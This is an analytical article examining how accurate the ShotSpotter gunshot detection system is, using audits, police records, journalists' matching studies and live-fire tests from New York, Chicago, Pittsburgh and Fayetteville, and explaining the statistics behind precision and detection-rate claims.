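SoundThinking attached five recordings from the first half of 2023 to show that unconfirmed alerts can be real, and said that even an untrained listener could recognize the gunshots. The recordings may well be of gunshots, but the company chose them from more than 5,800 alerts that the police did not confirm in those six months. Having independent experts listen to a random sample of those alerts would give a much better idea of how many were real.

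The auditors used the police department's own records and categories, but the company also accused the Comptroller of substituting "its own metric" for the judgment of the police. Elsewhere in the letter, SoundThinking attacked "the standard that NYPD uses".

Finally, SoundThinking said that the audit "measures the wrong thing". The company would rather be judged on whether police learn of gunfire immediately, respond quickly and save lives. Those are the right goals for a gunshot detector, but false alerts still matter, because an alert makes police aware of gunfire only if there was gunfire. The contract doesn't measure lives saved either, and the company did not propose that it should. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* instead offered the company's 90 percent guarantee and 97 percent accuracy rate as evidence that the system is reliable, but in New York the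 company could meet that guarantee however many false alerts it sent.

The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The police said there was no time for one, although almost six months remained. The city then renewed the contract for three years.

### Nine years of police records

The auditors had looked at eight months of the police spreadsheet. In December 2024, Brooklyn Defender Services, which provides legal aid to people accused of crimes, published an analysis of more than nine years of the spreadsheet, obtained under New York's freedom of information law. The records cover 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024, and the police had confirmed 16.57 percent of them. Fewer than 0.9 percent led officers to a gun, and 0.7 percent led to an arrest.

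In one column of the spreadsheet, the police mark each alert TRUE or FALSE. FALSE means only that the police did not confirm the alert, not that they found no gun was fired. Brooklyn Defender Services explains this, but its report also refers to "largely false alerts". As with the Comptroller's figures, the records can't show how many of the more than 62,000 alerts marked FALSE were real gunfire.

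Tom Chittum, who runs SoundThinking's forensic services, made that objection in *ShotSpotter Fires Back* and added that public defenders are not neutral because they want to keep ShotSpotter evidence out of court. They do have an interest, but police officers entered the data, and other people can request the same records. Chittum also made the fair point that percentages hide the thousands of crime scenes to which alerts have led police. The confirmed alerts, 16.57 percent of 75,266, number about 12,500. If June 2023 was typical, however, people had also called 911 about nearly three-quarters of them.

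The penalty clause can't be the main reason why so many alerts go unconfirmed, because it applied only from March 2022, and Brooklyn Defender Services found that the share of confirmed alerts had been low throughout the nine years. At most, the clause lowered that share further. Police confirmed 13 percent of alerts in the eight audited months, which is below the nine-year average, but the months the auditors chose may have been unusual.

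The records also contain stronger evidence of false alerts than the overall percentage. Alerts rise by 200 to 250 percent around the Fourth of July and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirm falls. Many of the extra alerts are probably fireworks, because if the increase were mostly gunfire, officers should find many more casings. Not every extra alert is a mistake, since some people fire guns to celebrate and officers may search less carefully on a busy night. Under New York's formula, each alert caused by fireworks raises the company's score.

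## Comparing alerts with what police find at the scene

New York's auditors compared alerts with what officers recorded after visiting the scene. Outsiders have used this check more than any other because it requires police records but no help from the vendor. An analyst finds each alert in the dispatch log, looks up how officers closed it, and counts the alerts where they reported evidence of gunfire. The result depends on what the log's categories mean, how carefully officers searched, and whether anyone updates the log when evidence turns up later.

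### What Chicago's dispatch log records

Chicago's dispatch center gives each alert an event number and sends officers, who report the outcome when they finish. If they found evidence of a crime, the center enters the code for that crime. Otherwise it usually enters one of several "miscellaneous incident" codes.

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), officers responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The log gave an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun. The report's summary puts this at 9.1 percent and its appendix at 10.9 percent:

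4,556 ÷ 50,176 alerts = 9.1 percent

4,556 ÷ 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome = 10.9 percent

The lower figure treats the 8,346 alerts without an outcome as if police had found nothing. The higher figure, 10.9 percent, leaves them out, which is fair if they were much like the others. If officers had found evidence after every one of them, the share would be 26 percent, but that is very unlikely. The center had also marked 8,379 alerts as duplicates, and the Inspector General's staff kept nearly all of these in the count. Because 8,379 is so close to 8,346, many of the alerts without an outcome may be duplicates, in which case 10.9 percent is the better figure.

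The share also depends on which crimes are counted. The 4,556 include 239 cases of unlawful handgun possession, which doesn't require anyone to have fired the gun. They leave out 766 cases of damage to vehicles and other property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. Adding all 766 would raise the share from 10.9 to 12.7 percent, which wouldn't change the overall finding.

Of the alerts with a recorded outcome, officers closed 70.5 percent as "Other Police Service". That label could apply whether officers found spent fireworks or nothing at all, so it can't show whether an alert was false.

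The Chicago Office of Inspector General assessed the system's "operational value", meaning whether the benefits to police justified the costs. It concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate such value, and it made no recommendations. It did not estimate how often the system mistook other sounds for gunshots. SoundThinking is right that the office audited how police used the product.

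The MacArthur Justice Center had already analyzed the same log. It found that 89 percent of alerts from July 2019 to mid-April 2021 led police to no evidence of a gun crime. The figure for the following year was 90.4 percent. The center's report *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* (2022) adds that 86 percent of the alerts in the first period didn't turn up any crime. The Inspector General's staff called the center's conclusion consistent with their own, but the two analyses were bound to agree because they used the same log and had 15 months in common. The center also described more than 40,000 of the responses as "unfounded", although the log doesn't show that they were.

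### How much evidence the log misses

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Analytics to critique the center's study. Edgeworth's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021) objects that the codes cover only the first visit to the scene, as New York's police said of their own spreadsheet. If a wounded person turns up at a hospital later, nobody changes the code.

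Edgeworth tested this with 911 calls reporting that a person had been shot. Officers closed only 49 percent of those calls with a gun-related code, both in districts with ShotSpotter (1,430 of 2,897) and in districts without it (469 of 963). Edgeworth argued that, by the center's logic, the other half also wasted police time. This is the strongest part of the critique. Some callers were presumably mistaken, so the log probably omits many shootings with a victim, but not necessarily half.

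The same figure gives a rough idea of what Chicago's 10.9 percent might mean. Let f be the share of real gunfire alerts for which officers record evidence. If they never record evidence of gunfire after a false alert, then:

precision = share of alerts with recorded evidence ÷ f

With f at 49 percent, precision would be 22 percent. The true precision is probably higher, because a shooting with a victim tends to leave more evidence than shots that hit nobody, so f for all gunfire should be smaller. But for precision to reach 97 percent, f would have to be about 11 percent, meaning that officers recorded evidence at only one real shooting in nine.

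Officers may not have searched thoroughly. Edgeworth Analytics found that the typical response to an alert closed with a miscellaneous code lasted 12 minutes, including the drive. The period the Inspector General reviewed also included the pandemic and the unrest of 2020. Police case files would show how often evidence turned up later, and Edgeworth says only those files contain an investigation's full outcome. But it presents no comparison of the files with the alerts, so it shows that the log is incomplete without showing by how much.

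The Chicago Office of Inspector General found another gap when it tried to link alerts to reports of police stops. It matched 1,056 alerts to stop reports by event number. It then searched the remaining reports for mentions of ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72. In 13 of them, officers had made the stop because of a particular alert but filed it under a different event number, so matching by event number had missed them.

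### What counts as a success

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reported a much more favorable result. The auditors classified 63 percent of alerts from 2018 to 2023 as "productive", compared with 61 percent of 911 calls about gunfire. But their definition of "productive" was very broad. Arrests, warnings and assistance made up only 1.3 of the 63 percentage points. The other 61.7 were alerts after which officers either wrote a report or decided that "no report" was needed.

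Officers closed 45 percent of alerts as needing no report, as one might expect when they find nothing at the scene. If those closures are not counted as productive, the productive share falls to about 18 percent for alerts and 16 percent for 911 calls. The two original figures were so close because this category contributed 45 percentage points to each.

Comparing alerts with 911 calls is still useful. Officers have trouble finding casings in the dark whether a sensor or a caller reported the shots, so judging both by the same standard removes some of the bias against the sensors. In Pittsburgh, alerts did about as well as calls on either definition. But calls about gunfire fell by roughly half between 2017 and 2024, and the people who still called may have been reporting clearer or more serious incidents than before.

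Fayetteville, North Carolina, keeps more detailed records of its alerts. Its police must enter the result of each one in a "ground truth" workbook, which has separate fields for casings, property damage, guns, victims, witnesses and arrests. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, analyzed 975 entries from the system's first 18 months for Duke University's Wilson Center. The workbook has no field for whether someone fired a gun, so Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if officers had entered any kind of evidence or written a report.

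On that test, police confirmed 320 of the 975 alerts, or 33 percent. The rate was 67 percent when somebody had also called 911 and 24 percent when nobody had. Two stricter tests, which use the city's dispatch records, gave lower rates:

| What counts as confirmation in Fayetteville | Alert only | 911 call only | Alert and call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evidence or report in the workbook | 23.7% | No data | 67.2% |
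| An incident number in the dispatch records | 17.8% | 18.0% | 49.1% |
| A match in the city's public list of crimes against persons | 1.5% | 5.8% | 13.2% |

The success rate for ShotSpotter alerts without a 911 call ranges from 1.5 to 23.7 percent, depending on the definition of success. The strictest definition requires a crime against a person, which makes it too strict for judging whether a gun went off, because shots into the air may not qualify. The figures for 911 calls cover the whole city and start 18 months before the sensors were switched on, so they allow only a rough comparison. A better one would need detailed records of 911 calls, but Fayetteville's police have to keep such records only for ShotSpotter.

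The workbook also shows that when nobody called 911, officers found casings after 23 percent of alerts for multiple gunshots, 11 percent of those for a single gunshot and 8 percent of those for "probable gunfire". Gettleman and Kendall suggest that a short-staffed department could give the last two groups lower priority.

More shots leave more casings, which could explain the higher rate for multiple gunshots. If police have an 11 percent chance of finding the casing from any one shot, and each search is independent, they have a 21 percent chance of finding at least one casing after two shots. That is close to the rate for multiple gunshots, so the difference could arise even if every alert were real and none of the single bangs were firecrackers.

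Gettleman and Kendall also compared monthly totals. The number of 911 calls about gunfire rose and fell with the number of recorded gun crimes (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation fell to 0.26 when they added ShotSpotter alerts to the calls. They took this as useful evidence that the total volume of alerts and calls doesn't track gun crime. However, the alerts began halfway through the period, while crime was falling, so adding them would have weakened the correlation even if they were all correct.

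### The range that police records allow

New York's records for June 2023 leave precision anywhere between 13 and 95 percent. A short formula shows where those limits come from and gives the limits for other cities. Suppose that officers are right about every alert they confirm and every alert they class as unfounded. The only unknown is then s, the share of unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire:

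precision = (confirmed + s × unconfirmed) ÷ all alerts

With New York's counts for June 2023, this becomes:

precision = (122 + 771s) ÷ 940

Each increase of 10 percentage points in s adds about 8 points to precision. Critics who quote 13 percent as the accuracy rate assume that s is 0, while sellers who count every alert as correct unless someone proves otherwise assume that s is 1.

Other cities' records show different ranges. The figures for Winston-Salem, North Carolina, come from *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

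| City | Alerts with evidence | Alerts classed as false | Possible range for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 13–95% |
| Chicago, 2020–2021 | 11% | No separate count | 11–100% |
| Pittsburgh | About 18% | 25% | 18–75% |
| Fayetteville, 2023–2025 | 33% | No separate count | 33–100% |
| Winston-Salem, from August 2021 | 43% | 1% | 43–99% |

The upper limits depend on how each department uses its labels. The share of alerts that Pittsburgh police labeled unfounded was 25 times the share that Winston-Salem police labeled false. The same product is unlikely to have been that much worse in Pittsburgh. More likely, some Pittsburgh officers write "unfounded" when they find nothing, while Winston-Salem officers require proof of another cause. VerBruggen concludes that few alerts are demonstrably wrong, which is true in most of these cities, but a firecracker seldom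 leaves proof that it set off a particular alert.

The lower limits aren't certain either, because some false alerts may be counted as confirmed. Officers might find a casing from an earlier shooting, and a gun-related report might concern a weapon that nobody fired. In New York, a mistaken 911 call is enough to confirm an alert.

Differences in how police search could explain much of the variation. VerBruggen describes a classification by the researchers Daniel Lawrence and Kenneth Novak. In some departments, often those with high crime and few officers, police only check quickly for victims and suspects. In others, they get out of their cars, search thoroughly and leave contact cards for possible witnesses. Some use dogs to find casings. A department that switched from quick checks to thorough searches would confirm more alerts even if the sensors did not improve.

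Officers in Winston-Salem found evidence after 43 percent of all alerts. Since precision can't exceed 100 percent, they must have found it after at least 43 percent of the real ones. If Chicago's police had been equally good at finding and recording evidence, Chicago's precision could have been no higher than about 25 percent. It could have been much higher only if Chicago's police were much worse at this, and they may well have been, given the 12-minute visits and the codes that nobody updates.

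This uncertainty affects people the police stop. In 10 of the 72 stop reports that the Chicago Office of Inspector General sampled, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as one reason for a stop or for how they conducted it. In one case, partly because of the many alerts nearby, they searched a man who had sworn at them and had something heavy in his pocket. They found no weapon. If many of those alerts were false, officers were treating the neighborhood as more dangerous than it was.

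### How to narrow the range

Narrowing the range requires more information about the unconfirmed alerts, but listening to a random sample of the recordings would be enough. In New York, a sample of 200 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts from June 2023 would give s to within about 6 percentage points and precision to within about 5, if the listeners made no mistakes.

The listeners would make some mistakes, since fireworks can sound much like gunshots. The organizers should therefore mix in recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks, without telling the listeners which is which. The error rates on the known sounds would show how far to trust the listeners' judgment of the others. The listeners should also work without seeing the vendor's classification.

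Police could also search some scenes more thoroughly. For one month, a department might pick one in ten alerts at random, give officers an hour at each scene, and send them back in daylight to look for casings and bullet holes. If officers confirmed 40 percent of those alerts and the usual 13 percent of the rest, the department would know that its ordinary searches miss a lot of evidence. Random selection matters because officers already stay longer when an incident looks serious. In Fayetteville, they spent about 19 minutes on scene when there was both an alert and a 911 call, but only 11 when there was just an alert.

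Video can confirm an alert by showing someone firing a gun, or contradict it by showing a teenager lighting a firecracker at the same time and place. Analysts would have to choose alerts by camera coverage before watching any footage, since police are more likely to save video of a shooting. The results would apply only to streets with cameras, which may differ from the rest of the area the gunshot sensors cover.

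The cheapest improvement would be better record-keeping. Officers could use separate codes for "found another cause" and "found nothing", and note how long they searched. When detectives or a hospital later confirm a shooting, someone could add that to the original entry. Keeping the same records for 911 calls would allow the comparison that was impossible in Fayetteville. Some real shots leave no trace, so better records would not settle every case, but they would reduce the number of unconfirmed alerts that each side can interpret as it likes.

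### Does 88 percent of gunfire go unreported?

The same missing information undermines a common claim in ShotSpotter's favor. In its critique of the MacArthur study, Edgeworth Analytics wrote that 88 percent of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. The figure comes from the Brookings report that SoundThinking also cites. In that report, *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, Carr and Doleac (2016) estimated that only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call about gunshots.

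The study counted the ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls in each police district for every hour from January 2011 to June 2013. It then used a regression to estimate how many more calls came in for each additional alert, and found about 0.124. The regression adjusted for the district, the hour of the day, the month, the year and the number of calls at the same hour the day before, because some places and times have more alerts and more calls.

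Carr and Doleac treated each alert as a real shooting, although they acknowledged there was "no reliable evidence" about how many were false. They left out New Year's Eve, New Year's Day and the week of July 4 because fireworks probably caused many false alerts then. They also cited interviews at seven police departments, where staff guesses of the share of alerts that were real ranged from 50 to 97 percent and averaged 67 percent.

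If nobody calls 911 about the sounds behind false alerts, the correction is simple:

true reporting rate = 12.4 percent ÷ precision

If half the alerts were false, the reporting rate would double to 24.8 percent. If 67 percent were real, the police staff's average guess, it would be 18.5 percent. If only 13 percent were real, New York's lower limit, people would be reporting 95 percent of gunfire and the sensors could add little. That last case is far-fetched, but it shows how much the claim depends on the share of alerts that are real.

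These corrections are probably too large, because people mistake fireworks for gunshots and call 911. If they called about false alerts as often as about real ones, the 12.4 percent would need no correction. However, the share of shootings with at least one call could be lower than 12.4 percent, because the regression counts repeat calls. If three neighbors phoned about one shooting and nobody phoned about the next two, the result would be an average of one call per shooting.

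Later figures suggest somewhat higher reporting rates. In Fayetteville, 21 percent of alerts had a matching 911 call. VerBruggen found that about 25 percent did in Chicago between January and September 2024. Both are shares of alerts, so they have the same weakness as the Washington estimate.

The sensors may also discourage people from calling. After Fayetteville installed them, gunshot calls fell by 37 percent inside the coverage zones and 20 percent elsewhere. Gettleman and Kendall caution that they can't attribute the difference to ShotSpotter. But if residents assume the police already know about the gunfire they hear, some of the gunfire that goes unreported in a city with sensors would have been reported without them.

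People report the worst shootings far more often than the average suggests. In the 2024 Chicago data, officers gave aid to a gunshot victim after 160 alerts, and only eight of those alerts had no 911 call. But SoundThinking says that during the 17 months the Inspector General studied, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. Elsewhere, the company counts 400 victims whom police found and helped in Chicago over five years. It may be using different definitions, but no one can reconcile the two numbers unless it publishes the underlying cases.

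## Counting the shootings the system missed

Police records of alerts don't include shootings that the system missed. To find those, outsiders can start with shootings that police know about from other sources, such as 911 calls or hospitals, and look for an alert near each one. The share with an alert is an estimate of the detection rate. This method needs no help from the vendor, and it avoids the dispute over alerts where police found nothing, because it uses only shootings that police have already recorded. However, it covers only gunfire that somebody noticed.

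### Matching gun crimes to alerts in Chicago

Reporters from the newspaper South Side Weekly and Type Investigations ran this check on Chicago for January 2023 to August 2024. They used three public datasets from the city, which give times and coordinates for all crimes, all homicides and nonfatal shootings, and all ShotSpotter alerts. The reporters took the gun crimes in the 12 police districts with sensors and dropped any that happened indoors or in a vehicle, since the company says the system isn't designed to detect those. They then looked for an alert within half a mile and one hour of each remaining crime.

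That left more than 5,000 homicides, nonfatal shootings and reckless discharges (dangerous gunfire that need not hit anyone). On average, 78 percent had an alert. The monthly rate ranged from 70 percent in July 2023 to 86 percent in February 2023, and never reached the 90 percent that Chicago's contract required. For homicides and nonfatal shootings alone, the average was 70 percent. The crimes without an alert included at least 180 homicides, more than 600 nonfatal shootings and more than 400 reckless discharges.

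These figures imply that about 85 percent of reckless discharges had an alert, an estimate that is probably too high. If a bullet hits nobody, police may learn of the shooting only because an alert led them to the casings, and such a case can never count as a miss. Police usually learn of a person with a gunshot wound whether or not the sensors work, so this bias affects the 70 percent figure less.

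### Why the wide window favors the vendor

The contract required ShotSpotter to place gunfire within 25 meters and report it in under 60 seconds. The reporters used a half-mile radius, which covers about a thousand times the area. They therefore gave the company credit for alerts that were late or sent officers to the wrong block, and for some that had nothing to do with the shooting.

A rough calculation shows how many unrelated alerts could have slipped in. The system sent about five alerts an hour across 117 square miles. If they were spread evenly, there would be a 6 percent chance of an unrelated alert within half a mile and an hour either side of any given shooting. Call this chance c. Then:

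true detection rate = (share with an alert − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If c is 6 percent, the detection rate falls from 78 percent to about 77. But c is probably higher, because alerts and shootings tend to occur in the same neighborhoods on the same nights. If c is 20 percent, the detection rate would be about 73 percent. Analysts could estimate c by moving every shooting back exactly one week and counting how many still match an alert.

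### What could make the system look worse than it is

The contract, like New York's, excluded small-caliber guns and guns with silencers, so some of the missed shootings may not have counted under it. The public data don't record silencers. The reporters considered both exceptions unlikely to matter much, because criminals rarely use silencers and police rarely trace such small-caliber handguns to gun crimes.

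The location codes are a bigger problem. Contract wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Accurate Location definition* limits "detectable gunfire" to shots fired fully outdoors, excluding doorways, vestibules, windows and vehicles. If Chicago's contract used the same wording, shots fired from a car at someone on the sidewalk would not count, even though the crime record might give the location as a street. The reporters' own examples include a drive-by shooting in August 2024 that killed two teenage boys and produced no alert.

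The city's data have gaps too. South Side Weekly reported that about 2.4 percent of alerts from the first seven months of 2023 are missing from the public dashboard. Each missing alert could make a detected shooting look like a miss, but together they would lower the 20-month average by less than one percentage point. The gaps in older data are less predictable. The Chicago Reader found that for 50 days between 2017 and May 2022, later versions of the dataset lacked at least 10 percent of the alerts in an early version, so the result of a match can depend on when the analyst downloaded the file.

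If all the detected shootings fell under the contract, about 60 percent of the 1,180 misses would have to be exempt for the system to meet its 90 percent target. For homicides and nonfatal shootings, about three in four misses would have to be exempt. Drive-bys and shootings in doorways could account for some of these, but that is a lot of exemptions, and the wide window tends to inflate the detection rate.

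Known shootings are also an unusual sample. SoundThinking cites estimates by Carr and Doleac that 0.5 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington led to a homicide, and that 2 to 7 percent in Washington and Oakland led to a reported assault with a dangerous weapon. The sensors could be better or worse at detecting the rest, so the 70 and 78 percent figures may not hold for all gunfire. But a fast alert matters most for shootings with victims.

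### What police records show

After a Chicago alderman mentioned a police report on missed shootings, the reporters requested it and received a spreadsheet of every fatal and nonfatal shooting from January 2023 to August 1, 2024. In the coverage area, 41 percent had no alert, a detection rate of 59 percent. The spreadsheet may include shootings indoors and in cars. If those made up about one in six, and none produced an alert, the detection rate for the rest would be about 70 percent, in line with the reporters' figure. The police did not answer questions about the spreadsheet. South Side Weekly elsewhere describes a police analysis that put detection at about 80 percent over 20 months, but does not explain the difference.

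Another set of police figures allows a rough cross-check. The Chicago Police Department's *ShotSpotter* (2024), a set of tables that SoundThinking has posted online, links 1,608 of the city's 2,889 shooting victims in 2023 to an alert. The tables include districts without sensors, so most of the other victims can't be counted as misses. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, as cited by SoundThinking, counted 2,124 shootings in ShotSpotter areas that year. If the Crime Lab was counting victims, about 76 percent of the victims in those areas had an alert.

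Police analyst Scott DeDore had tried the same check years earlier. The Chicago Reader's *Shots in the dark* (2024) describes spreadsheets in which DeDore tracked shootings that hit someone in the city's tenth district from October 2017 to July 2018.

| Who checked, and when | Which shootings | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 2023–2024 | Outdoor, including reckless discharges | 78% |
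| Reporters, 2023–2024 | Outdoor homicides and nonfatal shootings | 70% |
| Police spreadsheet, 2023–2024 | Fatal and nonfatal shootings | 59% |
| Police and Crime Lab totals, 2023 | Shooting victims | About 76% |
| Police analyst, 2017–2018 | Shootings that hit someone, one district | 47% |

DeDore's 47 percent comes from 63 detections in 135 shootings. The contract then in force promised only 80 percent and some of the shootings may have been indoors, but the system would have met that target only if 57 of the 72 misses were exempt. It detected nine of ten shootings in one four-week period and none of six in a later one, but these samples are too small to tell whether it was improving. The company still found the results useful, and added microphones after seeing DeDore's maps of the misses. Even so, the year-to-date detection rate stayed below half throughout the nine months.

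Records of missed shootings can also help explain why the system missed them. In December 2022, someone fired 55 rounds at a restaurant in Chicago's Back of the Yards neighborhood and wounded two men, but police got no alert. South Side Weekly's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Failed to Detect Hundreds of Shootings* quotes internal emails in which company staff blamed loud background noise and out-of-service sensors at three nearby locations. One manager expected replacements to take at least a month. A vice president wrote that he obviously could not tell the city about "a bunch of down sensors in that area". The detection rate on a given street therefore depends partly on sensor maintenance, and a citywide average does not show these local differences.

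### The city never found a breach

SoundThinking first responded to the reporters' findings by welcoming the "level of transparency" of the public ShotSpotter data. In December 2024, its attorney sent a statement calling the data behind the analysis "highly selective and misleading" and saying that the police department's own figures showed performance far above 90 percent. The attorney also considered it telling that the police had never found a breach of contract, even though the city stood to gain financially from one.

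The police tables do show a high score. They list 43,503 alerts in 2023 and 205 shootings that the system missed or put in the wrong place, and give performance as 99.5 percent. The formula differs slightly from New York's but has the same flaw:

score = 1 − (reported misses and location errors ÷ alerts)

During the 20 months the reporters studied, Chicago police received more than 70,000 alerts. The score could have dropped below 90 percent only if police had reported more than 7,000 errors, but the reporters found only a little over 5,000 outdoor shootings that police knew about. Even if the system had missed 5,000 of them and still sent 70,000 alerts, it would have scored 93 percent. The formula made a breach practically impossible to find, so a financial incentive to look for one would have little effect.

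The 205 errors are also hard to reconcile with other records. The reporters found about 500 homicides and nonfatal shootings without an alert in 2023. The police knew about all of them, so residents' failure to call 911 can't explain the shortfall. For a miss to be counted, somebody had to notice that there was no alert and report it, as the contract required. The statistician Ravi Shroff told South Side Weekly that the number of reported misses was "probably an underestimate of the actual misses".

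Yet police reported 575 errors by email in 2023, up to mid-December, nearly three times the number in the table. (The table gives 575 for 2021, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up.) When South Side Weekly first reported the emails in January 2024, it said they equaled less than 10 percent of outdoor shootings, which suggested that the company was meeting its target. It must have counted shootings more broadly than the later analysis did. The later analysis implies roughly 3,000 known shootings for the same months, and 575 errors are nearly 20 percent of that, close to the 22 percent the reporters found by matching records.

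Reported errors fell by 64 percent between 2021 and 2023, while the number of shooting victims in the city fell by 34 percent and alerts rose by 8 percent. The sensors may have improved, but police may also have reported fewer of the misses and the company may have sent more doubtful alerts, both of which would raise the score too.

### How the same misses give 98 percent or 78 percent

The following illustration uses the reporters' rounded counts. The only thing that changes is the number by which the 1,180 misses are divided:

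| Misses divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 1 − 1,180 ÷ 70,000 | 98% |
| Known shootings, at the published minimum | 1 − 1,180 ÷ 5,000 | 76% |
| Known shootings, at the number implied by the 78 percent rate | 1 − 1,180 ÷ 5,360 | 78% |

SoundThinking could therefore accept every miss the reporters found and still report 98 percent. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but only the lower rates measure misses against the known shootings they were drawn from. The 98 percent figure measures them against 70,000 alerts, most of which don't correspond to any of those few thousand shootings. Some of the alerts may be false, and some are duplicates, since the City of Chicago's *Violence Reduction* (2021), the notes to its alert dataset, says that one incident can produce several.

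The company could reply that the extra alerts are real gunfire that nobody reported, and that it deserves credit for detecting it. Even if that is true of all 70,000, the detection rate would be 98 percent only if the system had missed no unreported gunfire, while missing more than a fifth of the shootings police already knew about. If it caught 78 percent of both known and unreported shootings, there would have been about 90,000 shootings, of which it missed about 20,000.

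### Repeating the check on a replacement

Chicago could run the reverse check on whatever system it buys next. In October 2026 its chief procurement officer said trials in six police districts would let the city "independently evaluate vendors' claims", according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side* (2026). CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city has since said it is changing the plan.

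All six districts used to have ShotSpotter. At the rate of 2023 and 2024, they would have about 130 known outdoor shootings a month, or perhaps 90 now that violence has fallen. Three months of trials would measure a detection rate to within about 4 percentage points, more than enough to distinguish 78 percent from 90. The city would have to decide beforehand which shootings count and how close an alert must be to count as a detection. It should also leave out any shooting that police learned of only from an alert.

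The choice of denominator also matters when setting a target. ShotSpotter was scoring 99.6 percent by the Chicago Police Department's formula when it went offline in September 2024, yet the mayor's office said it was looking for technology that could detect incidents with 95 percent accuracy.

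## Testing the system with planned gunfire

Police records show a missed shooting only if somebody noticed it. In a live-fire test, police fire a gun into a bullet trap at a recorded time and place, then see whether the system sends an alert. The testers know about every shot, including those no neighbor would have reported, so they can calculate the detection rate directly.

*Draft Technical Report For SECURES Demonstration in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia* (Litch and Orrison, 2011) describes a live-fire test as the only practical way to measure a system's detection rate. Assessors from Texas State University studied SECURES, a rival of ShotSpotter, for the US Justice Department. They used police records to judge whether the system was useful, but not whether it was accurate.

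Field records are also a poor guide to location errors. Piza et al. (2023) cite a study in which the reported addresses of shootings were on average 60 to 90 feet from the matching alerts. Some of that distance may come from callers who gave only a rough location. Errors were smaller in tests with blanks, where the true position was known.

### How the sensors locate a shot

ShotSpotter's method of locating a sound from differences in arrival time is called multilateration. Suppose a shot reaches sensor A half a second before sensor B. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so the shooter is about 170 meters closer to A:

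distance to B − distance to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

The points that satisfy this equation form a curve on the map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the shooter is where the two cross. Sometimes they cross twice, so it may take a fourth sensor to tell which point is right.

If a sensor picks up only an echo off a building, arriving a tenth of a second late, the shooter will seem 34 meters farther from the sensor. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021) write in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* that four sensors are enough to show that one of the arrival times is wrong, but not to correct it. With five or more, the software can identify and discard the bad time. The company therefore installs more sensors than the minimum and looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit a single point.

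The same calculation works for a firecracker. An accurate location is therefore no evidence that the sound was a gunshot.

### The Pittsburgh test

Calhoun and seven colleagues, all employees and part-owners of ShotSpotter, analyzed a December 2018 test by Pittsburgh's police. Officers fired three handguns (9 mm, .40 and .45 caliber) from nine positions. At each position, they fired three single shots and three bursts of three with each gun, for a total of 324 shots in 162 incidents. The system detected all 162 incidents and located 96.9 percent of them to within 25 meters, missing that mark on about five. It detected 321 of the 324 individual shots.

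The company's advertised result comes from a later simulation. Calhoun and colleagues took the recorded arrival times and recalculated each location using only some of the sensors that had detected the shot. They drew 25 random sets of sensors for each firing position. With six sensors, the software placed 96.3 percent of incidents within 15 meters of their true locations.

SoundThinking says that live-fire testing in Pittsburgh located 96 percent of shots within 15 meters, but it doesn't mention the simulation or the six sensors. The number of sensors matters because the simulation doesn't show how often six sensors will detect a shot. Calhoun and colleagues warn that the simulation is a poor guide to how many sensors a city needs in wind, rain or traffic noise. The company says six to eight sensors contribute on average, so some alerts must rely on fewer.

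Max is mostly right to call Pittsburgh a best case, citing unusually dense sensors, a quiet night, and guns fired in parking lots and playing fields. The area around the firing positions had the equivalent of 19 to 32 sensors per square mile, compared with the 15 to 25 the company calls typical. The air was still and the trees were bare, which helps sound travel. But only five of the nine positions were parking lots or playing fields. The others were three street intersections and an overpass, and several positions were next to large buildings that produced sharp echoes. The hills also made the test harder than it would have been in a flat city.

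The authors' financial interest is a reason for caution, but they published recordings, arrival times and relative sensor positions so others could repeat the location calculations. Outsiders can't fully check how the software chose which arrival times to use, because the company keeps that method secret. Even so, the test is much better evidence than the company has published for its 97 percent accuracy figure. It supports the claim that ShotSpotter can locate outdoor handgun fire to within a few meters when enough sensors detect it clearly.

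We don't know how typical the result is. Calhoun and colleagues write that the company routinely tests its sensors in a new area before police start using them, so it should have results from many other cities. Publishing all of them would show how much performance varies.

A test before launch also can't show whether the system still works years later, after sensors have failed or new buildings have gone up. Max reports that Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, told a Chicago council hearing in 2021 that the company does not run validation tests on systems already in use. Clark said such tests were unnecessary because the company's long experience showed that the technology works.

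### How many shots are enough

Suppose a city wants to show that a system detects more than 90 percent of gunfire. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of detecting 29 independent shots in a row would be:

0.9²⁹ = 4.7 percent

If the system detected all 29 shots in a test, the city could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true detection rate is above 90 percent. A test of 28 shots would be slightly too small, because a system with a 90 percent detection rate would have a 5.2 percent chance of detecting them all. To show a rate above 97 percent with the same confidence, the city would need 99 detections in 99 shots.

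A 29-shot test is cheap, but it is hard on the vendor, because a single miss means failure. A longer test can allow some misses:

| Misses allowed | Shots needed to show better than 90% detection | Chance that a system with 95% detection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |

A system that detects 95 percent of shots would fail the 29-shot test about three times in four. A vendor could reasonably object to losing a contract over such a result, so both sides have reason to want a longer test.

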